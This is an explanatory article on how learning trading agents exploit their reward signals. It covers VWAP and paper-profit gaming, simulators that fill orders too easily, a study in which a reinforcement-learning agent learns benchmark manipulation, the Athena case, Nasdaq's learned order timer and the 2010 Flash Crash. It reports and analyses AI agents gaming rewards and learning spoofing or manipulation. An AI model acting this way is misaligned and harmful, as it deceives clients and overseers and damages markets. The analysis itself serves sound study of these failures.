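# How automated trading agents exploit their reward signals, and the harm this can do to markets

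## How trading agents are trained and how markets handle their orders

A trading agent is software that decides on its own when to place, change or cancel orders in a financial market. Banks, brokers and trading firms use these agents to trade shares, futures and currencies. Many follow rules written entirely by people, while others learn by trial and error. After each action, a learning agent receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. The reward might be the profit on a trade or the money saved on a client's purchase. It is a proxy for something a person wants, and an agent can sometimes increase the reward without achieving that goal. This is easier in markets than in most settings because trading rewards usually depend on prices, and the agent's own orders move prices.

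Most of the clear examples of agents exploiting their reward signals come from simulated markets. The closest case in a live market is a sell program that ran during the US crash of 6 May 2010, and it followed rules that people had written.

### The order book and market impact

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

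| Shares bid for | Price | Shares on offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| | €10.05 | 900 |
| | €10.03 | 500 |
| | €10.02 | 300 |
| 400 | €10.00 | |
| 600 | €9.99 | |
| 1,000 | €9.98 | |

The best bid is €10.00 and the best offer €10.02. Traders often treat the midpoint, €10.01, as "the price". Market makers, traders who continuously quote prices to buy and to sell, earn the two-cent gap.

Now someone sends a market order, an order to trade at once at the best price available, to buy 1,000 shares. The best offer covers only 300, so the order takes those at €10.02, then 500 at €10.03 and 200 at €10.05, for an average of €10.031. The best offer is now €10.05, and the midpoint has risen from €10.01 to €10.025. That rise is market impact, the change in price that a trader's own trading causes. Some of it may be temporary, if sellers soon post new offers at €10.02. Some may be permanent, if other traders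 suspect that the buyer knew something they didn't and raise their own prices.

A more patient buyer, starting from the original book, could post a limit order, which is an order to trade only at a stated price or better. Suppose the buyer bids for 1,000 shares at €10.01. This raises the best bid by a cent, the midpoint by half a cent, and the number of shares shown on the buying side by half. If the buyer cancels before anyone sells, the book returns to its original state. Cancelling is routine, and market makers do it constantly as prices shift, but it means an agent can move the quoted price without trading.

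A pension fund that wants a million shares cannot send the whole order to a book like this one. Its broker uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and trades them over time. If the 1,000 shares above go out as ten orders of 100, and sellers refill the offer at €10.02 each time, the average price falls from €10.031 to €10.02. But the market may rise in the meantime, or other traders may spot the pattern and buy first. Choosing the schedule means estimating market impact. The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders* covers an article in which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, called market impact "notoriously hard to model". This is one reason to let software learn the schedule from experience.

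### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. For example, an agent might have to buy 1,000 shares for a client within an hour. At each step it reads the state, which consists of the shares and minutes remaining and the best quotes in the order book. It then picks an action, such as buying 100 shares at the market price, posting a limit order, cancelling one, or waiting, and receives a reward. A natural reward is the arrival price (the market price when the client's order came in) minus the price paid, multiplied by the number of shares just bought. The market moves to a new state and the process repeats, over thousands of practice orders.

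Reinforcement learning differs from the more common use of machine learning in trading, where a model learns from past examples to forecast the next price and a separate rule, usually written by a person, turns the forecast into an order. The forecasting model is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, while a reinforcement learning agent is scored on what happens after it acts, including the effects of its own actions.

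Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, and researchers often use it in simulated markets. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and corrects that estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

- $s$ is the current state and $a$ the action the agent took in it.
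- $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate of the total reward that follows from taking $a$ in $s$.
- $r$ is the reward that arrived right after the action.
- $s'$ is the state that came next, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action $a'$ available there.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate: how far one experience shifts the estimate.
- $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, is the discount factor: how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

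The term in brackets measures surprise, meaning how far the reward plus the discounted next estimate differs from the old estimate. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the term is 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5 and the estimate rises to 2.35.

The discount factor, $\gamma$, sets the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. Suppose an agent already owns some shares. Selling them now brings a reward of 5. Buying more first brings −2 now, nothing at the next step, and 10 at the step after, because the purchase pushed up the price at which the agent sells. The second plan is worth −2 + 10$\gamma^2$, which is 0.5 when $\gamma$ = 0.5 and about 7 when $\gamma$ = 0.95. Buying first therefore becomes the better plan once $\gamma$ rises above roughly 0.84, even though the market and the reward stay the same. An agent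 that works an order all day needs a long horizon, but a long horizon also makes it worth learning a first move that lowers the immediate reward.

An agent also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet estimate, which is expensive with real money, so developers tend to train it on recorded data or in a simulator. Recorded prices do not react to the agent's orders, so an agent trained on them learns about its own market impact only through whatever formula the developers add. In a simulator where other traders respond to the order book, the agent can learn that its orders affect what those traders do.

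### What counts as reward exploitation

An agent exploits its reward when it raises the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, uses the research term "specification gaming" for this and illustrates it with a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but it drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing.

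The reward for the execution agent above has a similar flaw. It counts only the shares the agent buys, with no penalty for shares left unbought. So the agent can buy only when the price dips below the arrival price. On a rising day, it might get a very good average price but buy only a third of the client's order.

People easily confuse this with three other things that go wrong in trading.

A coding fault makes the program do something other than what its developers wrote down on purpose, such as sending each order twice. The remedy is to correct the code. An agent that leaves two thirds of an order unbought may be running flawless code. (The line blurs when the slip sits in the reward formula itself, say a plus sign where a minus belongs: a programmer made a mistake, and training then drives the agent to make the most of it.)

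An agent with a bad forecast buys because its model predicts that the price will rise, and then the price falls. The client loses money, but the reward also falls, so further training discourages the mistake. When an agent exploits its reward signal, the reward rises, so further training reinforces the behaviour. The reward record is therefore the first thing to check when something has gone wrong.

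Manipulation that an agent learned can produce the same orders as manipulation that someone programmed on purpose. Spoofing, for instance, means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. A person can write that strategy into an algorithm before it trades, or, as the AFM warns, a self-learning algorithm could arrive at it without anyone having written it, because misleading buy orders improved the price at which it sold.

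Whether an agent has served its purpose also depends on whose purpose it is. Large investors usually trade through brokers, so the client who wants the shares is separate from the firm that runs the agent. The firm earns a fee and wants to report a good score. In the example of the half-finished purchase, the client loses even though the firm reports an excellent score. Everyone else in the market, from market makers to savers, relies on prices that reflect real supply and demand, but has no say in how the client or the firm defines success.

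The idea of an exploited reward fits less well when a firm trades its own money. AFM describes an adaptive algorithm that, without inside information, detects a pension fund's large purchase from the traces it leaves in the order book and buys ahead of it, so the fund pays more. The algorithm is rewarded for profit, which is what the firm wanted, so this is more a case of harm to other market users than of an exploited reward. If the same algorithm had made its profit through unlawful orders, the firm could fairly claim that it never wanted that kind of profit, at least until it noticed the orders and left the agent running.

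### How far learning agents trade today

Surveys tend to group very different systems under "AI". Fixed-rule algorithms are widespread. ESMA regards professional trading without computer algorithms as the exception, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary. But the EU definition of algorithmic trading is broad and doesn't require an algorithm that learns. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that trading can count as algorithmic even when people control the process, as long as an algorithm set some parameter of the order by itself.

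Machine-learned forecasts are also common, at least among specialists. Bagattini (2024), citing a 2023 AFM study, reported that Dutch trading firms used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms. For *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), the AFM surveyed 323 firms in the first half of 2025. Of the 36 proprietary traders (firms that trade their own money), 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Of those 26, 62% used it to predict prices and 65% to tune the parameters of trading algorithms. Tuning may only mean that a model adjusts settings within otherwise fixed rules.

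There is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. In the same survey, 13 firms, or 29% of those using machine learning, reported some use of it, compared with 36 that used supervised learning, the technique behind most forecasts. AFM does not report what those 13 firms do with it. *Summary and key findings from ESMA's TRV on AI* says that ESMA described one use in 2023, setting the size and timing of the small orders into which brokers split a large one. So some reinforcement learning agents probably shape live orders, but it is unknown how many do or how much freedom they have.

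Agents built on language models are spreading fastest, but mostly for work other than trading. In a survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents already deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave any of them broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents for tasks such as executing trades. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 196 firms responded, but the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and do not represent the whole sector.

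*Agents of change*, a speech by Bank of England deputy governor Breeden, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Presumably "AI" there means newer agents, since execution algorithms have long chosen the timing of orders on their own. Hong Kong's securities regulator found a slightly different picture at 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. Six used agentic AI and five more were piloting it. The uses included some trading-related activities, which HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* does not specify.

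The lowest numbers come from ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). In 728 responses collected in the third quarter of 2025, firms described 836 uses of AI, of which ten were algorithmic trading and three were high-frequency trading. I'd treat these thirteen cases as a minimum for Europe. ESMA asked each firm for only its three main uses, chosen by impact on clients or by cost savings, according to Linklaters' *EU securities authority launches AI survey*, and a proprietary trading algorithm may well rank low on both. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses, while the Netherlands, which has dozens of proprietary traders, supplied eight. Around the same time, ESMA (2026) justified new guidance to supervisors partly by the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

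## Agents scored on a price they can move

A broker judges a trade by comparing the price paid with a benchmark price, which usually comes from the same market. An agent's orders can therefore move both. If they raise the benchmark by more than they raise the price the agent pays, its score improves even though the client is worse off, and this can happen without false orders or faulty code.

### Beating the average price

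Many brokers compare the prices they pay with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by trade size. The comparison seems fair because VWAP also rises when news lifts the whole market, so the broker doesn't take the blame for the higher price.

Suppose a share trades at $100.00 when a client asks an agent to buy 50,000 shares. The agent buys quickly, which pushes the price up, and pays $100.40 on average. Other traders, most of whom arrive later, exchange another 50,000 shares at an average of $100.44. The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is then $100.42. The agent has beaten VWAP by 2 cents a share and reports a saving of $1,000, but the client has paid 40 cents a share more than the price at the time of the order, or $20,000 in total.

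A line of algebra shows why the score misses this. If $s$ is the agent's share of all trading in the period, then

$$\text{VWAP} - P_{\text{agent}} = (1-s)\,(P_{\text{others}} - P_{\text{agent}})$$

The reward does not depend on the arrival price. The agent scores well whenever other traders pay more than it does, and it can make this happen by buying early and pushing up the price for everyone else. The factor $(1-s)$, where $s$ is the agent's share of trading volume, also reduces the penalty for overpaying. This is because the agent's own trades are part of the average, so an agent that did all the trading would match VWAP exactly at any price.

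If the agent had spread its purchases over the day, and it and the other traders had paid $100.05 on average, its score would have been zero and the client's cost would have been $2,500. Training on VWAP favours the fast plan, which costs the client $17,500 more.

The same numbers can also arise innocently. If news would have lifted the price to $100.40 anyway, the agent did well to finish slightly below the average. Telling the two cases apart requires estimating what the price would have been without the agent's orders, because nobody observes that price.

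### Profit on paper

An agent that manages a holding is often rewarded at each step with the change in the total value of its cash and shares. Frequent rewards speed up training ("the denser, the better", according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, a 2021 survey). But to calculate a reward at every step, the developers have to value shares the agent has not sold, and the obvious choice is to use the quoted price.

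Suppose the agent holds 10,000 shares at $50.00. It buys 1,000 more at an average of $50.05, which lifts the quoted price to $50.10.

| | Shares | Quoted price | Value of shares | Cash spent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 10,000 | $50.00 | $500,000 | – | $500,000 |
| After | 11,000 | $50.10 | $551,100 | $50,050 | $501,050 |

The step reward is $1,050, although the agent has spent $50,050 and received no cash. Nearly all of the reward comes from a paper gain of 10 cents on each share the agent already owned. A second purchase of the same size would earn a reward of $1,150, because the agent now holds more shares.

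Whether the purchase makes money depends on how the market responds when the agent sells. If selling moves the price as much as buying does, one cent per 100 shares, then selling all 11,000 shares drives the price from $50.10 to $49.00, for an average of $49.55 and proceeds of $545,050. After subtracting the cost of the extra shares, the agent has $495,000. Without the purchase, it would have sold 10,000 shares at an average of $49.50 as the price fell from $50.00 to $49.00, and ended with the same $495,000, so the purchase earned $1,050 in reward but no profit. If half of the 10-cent rise had faded before the sale, the purchase would have lost $550.

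The later rewards correct for this. The sale brings a reward of −$6,050, so the total is −$5,000, the same as without the purchase. An agent that counts every reward equally and has to sell in the end gains nothing by buying first. But developers often end a practice run while the agent still holds shares, so the agent never receives the negative reward. Discounting also weakens the correction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a sale 20 steps later, the loss of $6,050 counts for only about $736, so buying first scores +$314, while holding and then selling scores −$608.

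One fix is to value the holding at what the agent would get by selling it immediately. The purchase then earns exactly zero. The agent can turn the paper gain into cash only if other traders keep buying at the higher price, which is what a pump and dump depends on.

### What each reward leaves out

Researchers have tried many rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* describes a study that tested seven, based on different measures of profit and risk. The table covers four common ones for an agent that buys or holds shares. Shortfall and slippage are costs, so the reward is the negative of each.

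| Reward | What it measures | What it leaves out | How an agent can raise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit per step | Change in the value of cash and shares | The cost of selling the holding | Buy more of what it already owns |
| Shortfall against arrival price | Price paid minus the price when the order came in | Unbought shares, and how the agent got its price | Buy only on dips, or mislead sellers |
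| VWAP slippage | Price paid minus the average of all trades | The rise the agent caused | Buy early, so that others pay more |
| Sharpe ratio | Average return divided by its variability | Rare large losses | Smooth the prices that value its holding |

For execution, shortfall against the arrival price has the clearest advantage because it counts the agent's own market impact as a cost, but it is noisy. Suppose unrelated news typically moves the average price up or down by a dollar. On 50,000 shares that is $50,000, far more than the $17,500 difference between the fast plan and the patient one. A developer would need about 65 orders under each plan before the difference reached two standard errors. Using VWAP as the benchmark removes much of the noise, but also much of the agent's impact. Subtracting the movement of a broad market index from the shortfall is a reasonable compromise, because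 one client's order barely moves an index.

Repairs can also introduce a new price for the agent to move. The usual way to deal with unbought shares is to charge the agent as if it had bought them at the last price of the day. An agent with many shares still to buy then gains if it can push that price down.

The Sharpe ratio penalises erratic returns, but an agent that moves the price can make its returns look steadier without reducing the underlying risk. Suppose a shareholding returns +0.4%, −0.2%, +0.4% and −0.2% over four days. The average is 0.1% and the standard deviation 0.3%, so the ratio (ignoring interest) is 0.33. If the agent buys enough shares just before the close on each losing day to hold the price at the previous day's close, the recorded returns become +0.4%, 0%, +0.2% and 0%. The ratio rises to 0.90, before the cost of those purchases.

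### Simulators that fill orders too easily

A simulator has to determine whether each of the agent's practice orders would have traded. If it gets this wrong, the agent can earn reward in a way that would not work in the real market.

Suppose an order book has bids for 400 shares at €10.00 and a midpoint of €10.01. The agent adds a bid for 100 shares at €10.00. Many exchanges fill bids at the same price in the order they arrived, so the 400 shares ahead of the agent's bid must trade or be cancelled before the agent buys anything. A crude simulator ignores this queue and fills the agent's bid as soon as the recorded data contain any trade at €10.00.

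Suppose the agent does this ten times. The simulator fills all ten orders, each a cent below the midpoint, and credits the agent with €10. In a live market perhaps three would fill, mostly when somebody sold enough shares to clear the whole queue. If the midpoint then fell to €9.98, the agent would lose €6. Traders call this adverse selection, meaning that an order tends to fill when the trade is bad for its owner. The agent has learned to profit from the gap between bid and offer in a simulator that leaves out this risk.

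If a simulator fills market orders of any size at the best quoted price, the agent learns to trade in sizes that would empty a real order book.

Unlike the VWAP agent, whose score stays high in live trading while the client loses money, an agent that has exploited its simulator performs excellently in training but disappointingly in live trading. Developers can easily mistake this drop for the effect of a change in market conditions, especially if they have tested the agent only in the simulator used to train it.

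### Contracts that pay on a benchmark

An agent's reward can also depend on a price through contracts it holds outside the market where it trades. A financial benchmark is a published price or rate used to settle other contracts. Zhang (2019) gives the S&P 500 share index and the VIX volatility index as examples, and notes that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades that determine it. A trader who holds many of these contracts may therefore profit by moving the benchmark with a small amount of trading. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) treats this as the central difficulty in designing a benchmark, since the data come from people whose profits depend on the result.

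A simple model shows when it pays. Suppose a trader holds contracts that gain when the benchmark rises, and buys shares to raise it:

$$\text{gain} = wH\lambda q - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda q^2$$

- $H$ is the number of contracts, each worth one dollar more when the benchmark rises by a dollar.
- $q$ is the number of shares the trader buys.
- $\lambda$ is the price rise per share bought.
- $w$ is the fraction of that rise that reaches the benchmark.

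The term with $H$ is the profit on the contracts. The other term is what the trader overpays for the shares, assuming they later fall back to their original value. The gain is largest at $q = wH$, so a trader without contracts should buy no shares, and a trader with more contracts should buy more.

If a trader holds 100,000 contracts tied to a benchmark, every 100 shares bought raises the share price by one cent, and half of that rise reaches the benchmark, then buying 10,000 shares raises the price by $1. The trader overpays by $5,000 for the shares and gains $50,000 on the contracts.

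*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies whether a learning agent would arrive at this kind of trading. It follows an earlier simulated market, from *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019), that had no learning agent. One trader, the manipulator, holds contracts that pay according to a benchmark calculated from trades in the market. The background traders have no stake in the benchmark and use zero-intelligence strategies, which are simple rules for placing orders without trying to outguess anyone.

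The researchers tried two types of manipulator, one that followed hand-written zero-intelligence rules and one that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces simpler tables of estimates. A manipulator could profit from both its trades and the contracts, so it could lose money on a trade and still profit overall if the trade moved the benchmark far enough.

The manipulation was profitable. Shearer and Rauterberg measured each trader's surplus, the gain from trading at prices better than the trader's own valuation. The manipulator's surplus from trading fell, but its surplus from the contracts rose significantly. Surplus from trading also fell for the market as a whole, though the total for everyone who traded rose when the manipulator's contract profit was included.

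That last result doesn't count the losses of the people on the other side of the contracts, who may never trade in this market. Suppose the manipulator gains 100 on its contracts and gives up 30 in trading, while the background traders lose 5. The traders together are 65 better off, but the people on the other side of the contracts lose 100. Counting everyone, the loss is 35, exactly the fall in trading surplus. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that manipulation hurts both the market and these outside investors.

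The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to give up trading profit for a larger gain elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how much the agent would earn in a real market, where skilled traders might notice the pattern and sell to it at inflated prices. Because the researchers included the contracts in the agent's profit, the case resembles a firm trading its own money. The agent did what the reward was meant to encourage, and this harmed others. In a 2021 draft, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman examine how rules against manipulation apply to such an agent.

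Cartea (2023), in the later paper *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, or place misleading orders, and found that market conditions on Nasdaq favour this.

### Athena: people who programmed a price move

Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, made money in much the same way in a live market, but people had designed its algorithms to do so. In October 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned the firm for trades it made between June and December 2009. The SEC called it the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trader.

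Nasdaq ends each day with a closing auction, which fills orders at a single price not far from the last prices before the close. Often there are more orders to buy than to sell, or the reverse. According to the National Law Review (2014), Nasdaq first published the size of this imbalance ten minutes before the end of trading. The scheme then went as follows, in the case of too many buyers:

1. Athena placed an order to sell in the auction, to fill the imbalance.
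2. It bought shares in the ordinary market to cover that sale.
3. In the last two seconds, an algorithm with the code name Gravy bought heavily and pushed the price up.
4. The auction took place at the higher price, and Athena sold there.

As a made-up example, suppose Athena has agreed to sell 100,000 shares in the auction. It buys 60,000 quietly at $20.00, then 40,000 in the final seconds at an average of $20.03, which lifts the price to $20.05. If the auction clears at $20.05, Athena makes $3,800, and $3,000 of that comes from the shares it bought before the push. The auction order is like the benchmark contract in the experiment above, because its value depends on a price that the late trades can move.

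The SEC (2014) found that Athena's late trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave Athena's auction orders priority over others, and more than 98% of those orders filled at least in part. The high fill rate mattered because Athena could push the price with confidence only if it knew its auction order would trade. In internal emails, Athena employees referred to "owning the game". Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

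Nothing in the case suggests that Gravy learned anything. The people at Athena understood what the late trades did to prices. But an agent that held the same auction orders and received the day's profit as its reward would have an incentive to buy in the last two seconds, even if nobody told it to.

### Nasdaq's order type with a learned timer

In September 2023 the SEC approved an order type that relies on a reinforcement learning agent. The agent belongs to the exchange and controls how long certain orders must wait before they can trade. It places no orders of its own, so it cannot push a price up by buying.

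The orders are Midpoint Extended Life Orders, or M-ELOs. They are hidden from other traders and execute at the midpoint between the best bid and offer in the national market. Nasdaq introduced them in 2018 for investors who care more about a good price than a fast trade. Each order had to wait half a second before it could execute. The wait protects these investors from adverse selection, because a price that is about to move has time to do so before they trade. Nasdaq cut the wait to 10 milliseconds in 2020. Customers still complained that it was sometimes too long, and the exchange turned to an agent that varies the wait with market conditions.

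Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*, set out the design. The agent uses a form of Q-learning with a neural network of more than 35,000 parameters. Every 30 seconds, for each stock, it reads 142 pieces of data and chooses to keep the wait or to change it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds in either direction. Its reward combines two measures:

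$$R = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i q_i\,(MO_i^{\text{agent}} - MO_i^{10})}{\sum_i q_i} + (1-\lambda)\,(FR^{\text{agent}} - FR^{10})$$

- $FR$ is the fill rate, the number of shares traded divided by the number that came in.
- $MO$ is the markout, the movement of the midpoint in the second after a trade. Nasdaq wants it small.
- The superscript 10 marks the comparison with a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds.
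- $q_i$ is the size of trade $i$, and $\lambda$ (here a weight, unrelated to market impact) sets the balance between the two measures.

Kafkes and colleagues define markout as a positive number that counts as a penalty, but the printed formula adds it, so a worse markout would raise the reward. They report lower markouts, so the software presumably stores markout as a negative number.

The reward needs to include both the fill rate and the markout. A shorter wait raises the fill rate almost automatically, because fewer customers cancel before their orders can trade. An agent rewarded only for the fill rate would cut the wait to the minimum and remove the protection that customers chose M-ELO for. The markout counters this incentive, though it covers only price changes in the first second.

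The exchange also put limits around the agent, which the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) describes in detail:

- The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and, in normal conditions, stays between 0.25 and 2.5.
- When a stock's price becomes unusually unstable, a separate rule overrides the agent and sets the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least 750 milliseconds.
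- Nasdaq retrains the agent weekly, outside market hours, and uses the new version only if it does better on the two measures.
- It keeps every version for the SEC to examine, and warns traders before a new version if it expects either measure to change by 10% or more.
- It needs SEC approval to change the inputs, the range of waits or the size of the steps, but not to retrain.

The SEC accepted that anyone, including Nasdaq, would find it "immensely difficult" to predict how long a particular wait would be. It relied instead on the fixed limits, which apply regardless of what the agent learns.

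Nasdaq argued that manipulating the timer would cost a customer more than it was worth, since the agent uses so many inputs and responds to market-wide conditions rather than to activity in M-ELOs. The SEC found the claim about costs reasonable, noting that M-ELOs made up about 0.12% of US share trading by value in July 2023. The claim about inputs is harder to accept, because the inputs Kafkes and colleagues list include the number of firms placing M-ELO sell orders and the number of M-ELO bids still waiting. In a thinly traded stock one customer could change both, though the gain would be only a couple of milliseconds.

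The simulator is a bigger concern. Kafkes and colleagues trained the agent by running orders from the first quarter of 2022 through a model of the M-ELO market. For waits other than 10 milliseconds, they guessed when customers would have cancelled by drawing at random from each customer's past habits. The simulator closely matched the historical trades at 10 milliseconds, but the agent would never choose that wait. It chooses much shorter waits, for which there was no record to check against, and the simulated customers could not change their habits in response to them.

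In this simulator the fill rate rose by 20.3% and the markout fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq added these to report a combined improvement of 31.7%, which has no clear meaning because the two percentages measure different things. For a quarter of the stocks, markouts worsened by 1.1% or more. A timer that jumped at random among the permitted values raised the simulated fill rate by roughly 22%, so the gain in fills came from shorter waits in general, and the agent seems to have contributed only the better markout.

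Nasdaq finished introducing the new timer in the second quarter of 2024. That July its chief executive, Adena Friedman, cited a 20% improvement in fill rates and a 20% increase in volume (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*). But in Nasdaq's own monthly statistics, the fill rate fell in all seven order-size groups between March 2024, the last full month of the old timer, and May. It fell from 86% to 80% for the smallest orders and from 10.9% to 10.3% for the largest. Markouts got worse in six of eight trade-size groups.

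Both figures could be right. Small orders fill far more often than large ones, so if customers sent more small orders, the overall fill rate could rise while the rate in every group fell. Friedman may also have used a different period. Comparing two months cannot isolate the timer's effect, but the pattern is what one would expect from an agent that did well in a simulator whose customers behaved differently from real ones.

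## The crash of 6 May 2010: a sell program with a volume target and no price limit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash, US share prices and share-index futures plunged, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. An algorithm executing a very large sell order kept following its instructions while the price collapsed. People had chosen its rule and settings, and it did not learn or have a reward to increase. But its rule depended on trading volume, which its own orders could affect, much as the VWAP agent's orders affected its benchmark.

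In September 2010, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the official account of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

### The order

The seller was a mutual fund company, which Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies as Waddell & Reed. Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled markets that day, and the company wanted to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 for each point of the S&P 500 share index, so the order was worth about $4.1 billion. If the market fell, the gain on the futures would offset part of the loss on the shares.

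The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Brokers use volume targets because a busy market can usually absorb more selling than a quiet one. Within the previous year, the seller had sold a similar amount using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

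Each ten-point drop in the average selling price cost the seller $37.5 million (75,000 contracts at $500 each), a loss the rule did not take into account.

### The fall and the five-second halt

The timeline combines findings by CFTC and SEC staff with prices from *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Duffy chaired CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades. Times are Eastern.

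| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:00 | The E-mini trades at about 1,142 points |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:45:27 | The price is just under 1,070 |
| 2:45:28 | The price reaches 1,056 and the exchange halts trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| About 2:48 | The price is back to 1,097 |
| About 2:52 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is close to its level before the plunge |

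When trading halted, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number that morning.

In the last half-second, several traders together sold 1,100 contracts into a nearly empty order book, and the price fell by 12.75 points. Over the four days to 6 May, there had typically been roughly 500 contracts at the best bid. If there had been as many at each of the next few prices down, the same sales would have moved the price by about half a point.

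Stop orders added to the fall. A stop order to sell becomes active once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. Duffy described a stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 that drove the price to 1,060.25 and activated others, which took it to 1,059. This drop activated another order for 150, which took the price to 1,056. More stops were waiting below that level when an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter and cancel orders. Buyers returned, and the price rose by 40 points in three minutes.

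Individual shares fared worse than the futures, because many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades were for small investors.

### How the volume target fed on itself

A volume target works badly when the extra volume comes from traders who pass the same contracts to one another. High-frequency firms, which trade very fast and rarely hold large positions for long, bought some of the program's contracts and soon resold them. Those resales added to the volume, and the program responded by sending orders faster.

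Suppose other business in the market amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. Then

$$V_t = 10{,}000 + k \times 0.09\,V_{t-1}$$

where $V_t$ is the volume in minute $t$. If $k$ = 1, volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells 990 contracts a minute. If $k$ = 10, and volume starts at 10,000, the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,710 in the second, 2,439 in the third and 3,095 in the fourth. Its selling has more than tripled, although nobody new has come to buy. Above $k$ ≈ 11, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale, and the formula has no ceiling.

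CFTC and SEC staff found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, just before the halt, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holding rose by only about 200. They were passing on nearly all the contracts they bought. A program that used only volume could not distinguish this trading from a rush of willing buyers.

CME Group's five-minute volume figures show roughly how fast the target allowed the program to sell. From 2:30 to 2:35, about 14,800 contracts traded per minute, so the 9% target allowed sales of about 1,330 per minute. From 2:40 to 2:45, volume was 49,500 per minute, which allowed about 4,460. Not all of this increase came from the loop, since frightened investors were selling too. But the allowed rate more than tripled while the price was falling, when a person watching the price would probably have slowed down.

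### What the high-frequency firms did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They looked for intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but ended with small positions. They labelled the 16 most active accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, almost 200, "Market Makers". They sorted the accounts using data from the three days before the crash, so that the groups would not be defined by what happened during it.

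Neither group could have absorbed the order. The High Frequency Traders' combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts over the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. Between 2:32 and the halt, investors building large positions together sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. A third group, whose members were probably buying futures and selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

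The researchers then compared each group's holdings with the price second by second to test whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour. Normally, when the price fell by one tick (a quarter of a point), High Frequency Traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second. During the plunge the estimate was about 33, which was not a statistically significant difference. Market Makers normally bought about 15 contracts when the price fell by a tick, but during the plunge they bought about one, and some of their response shifted to later seconds.

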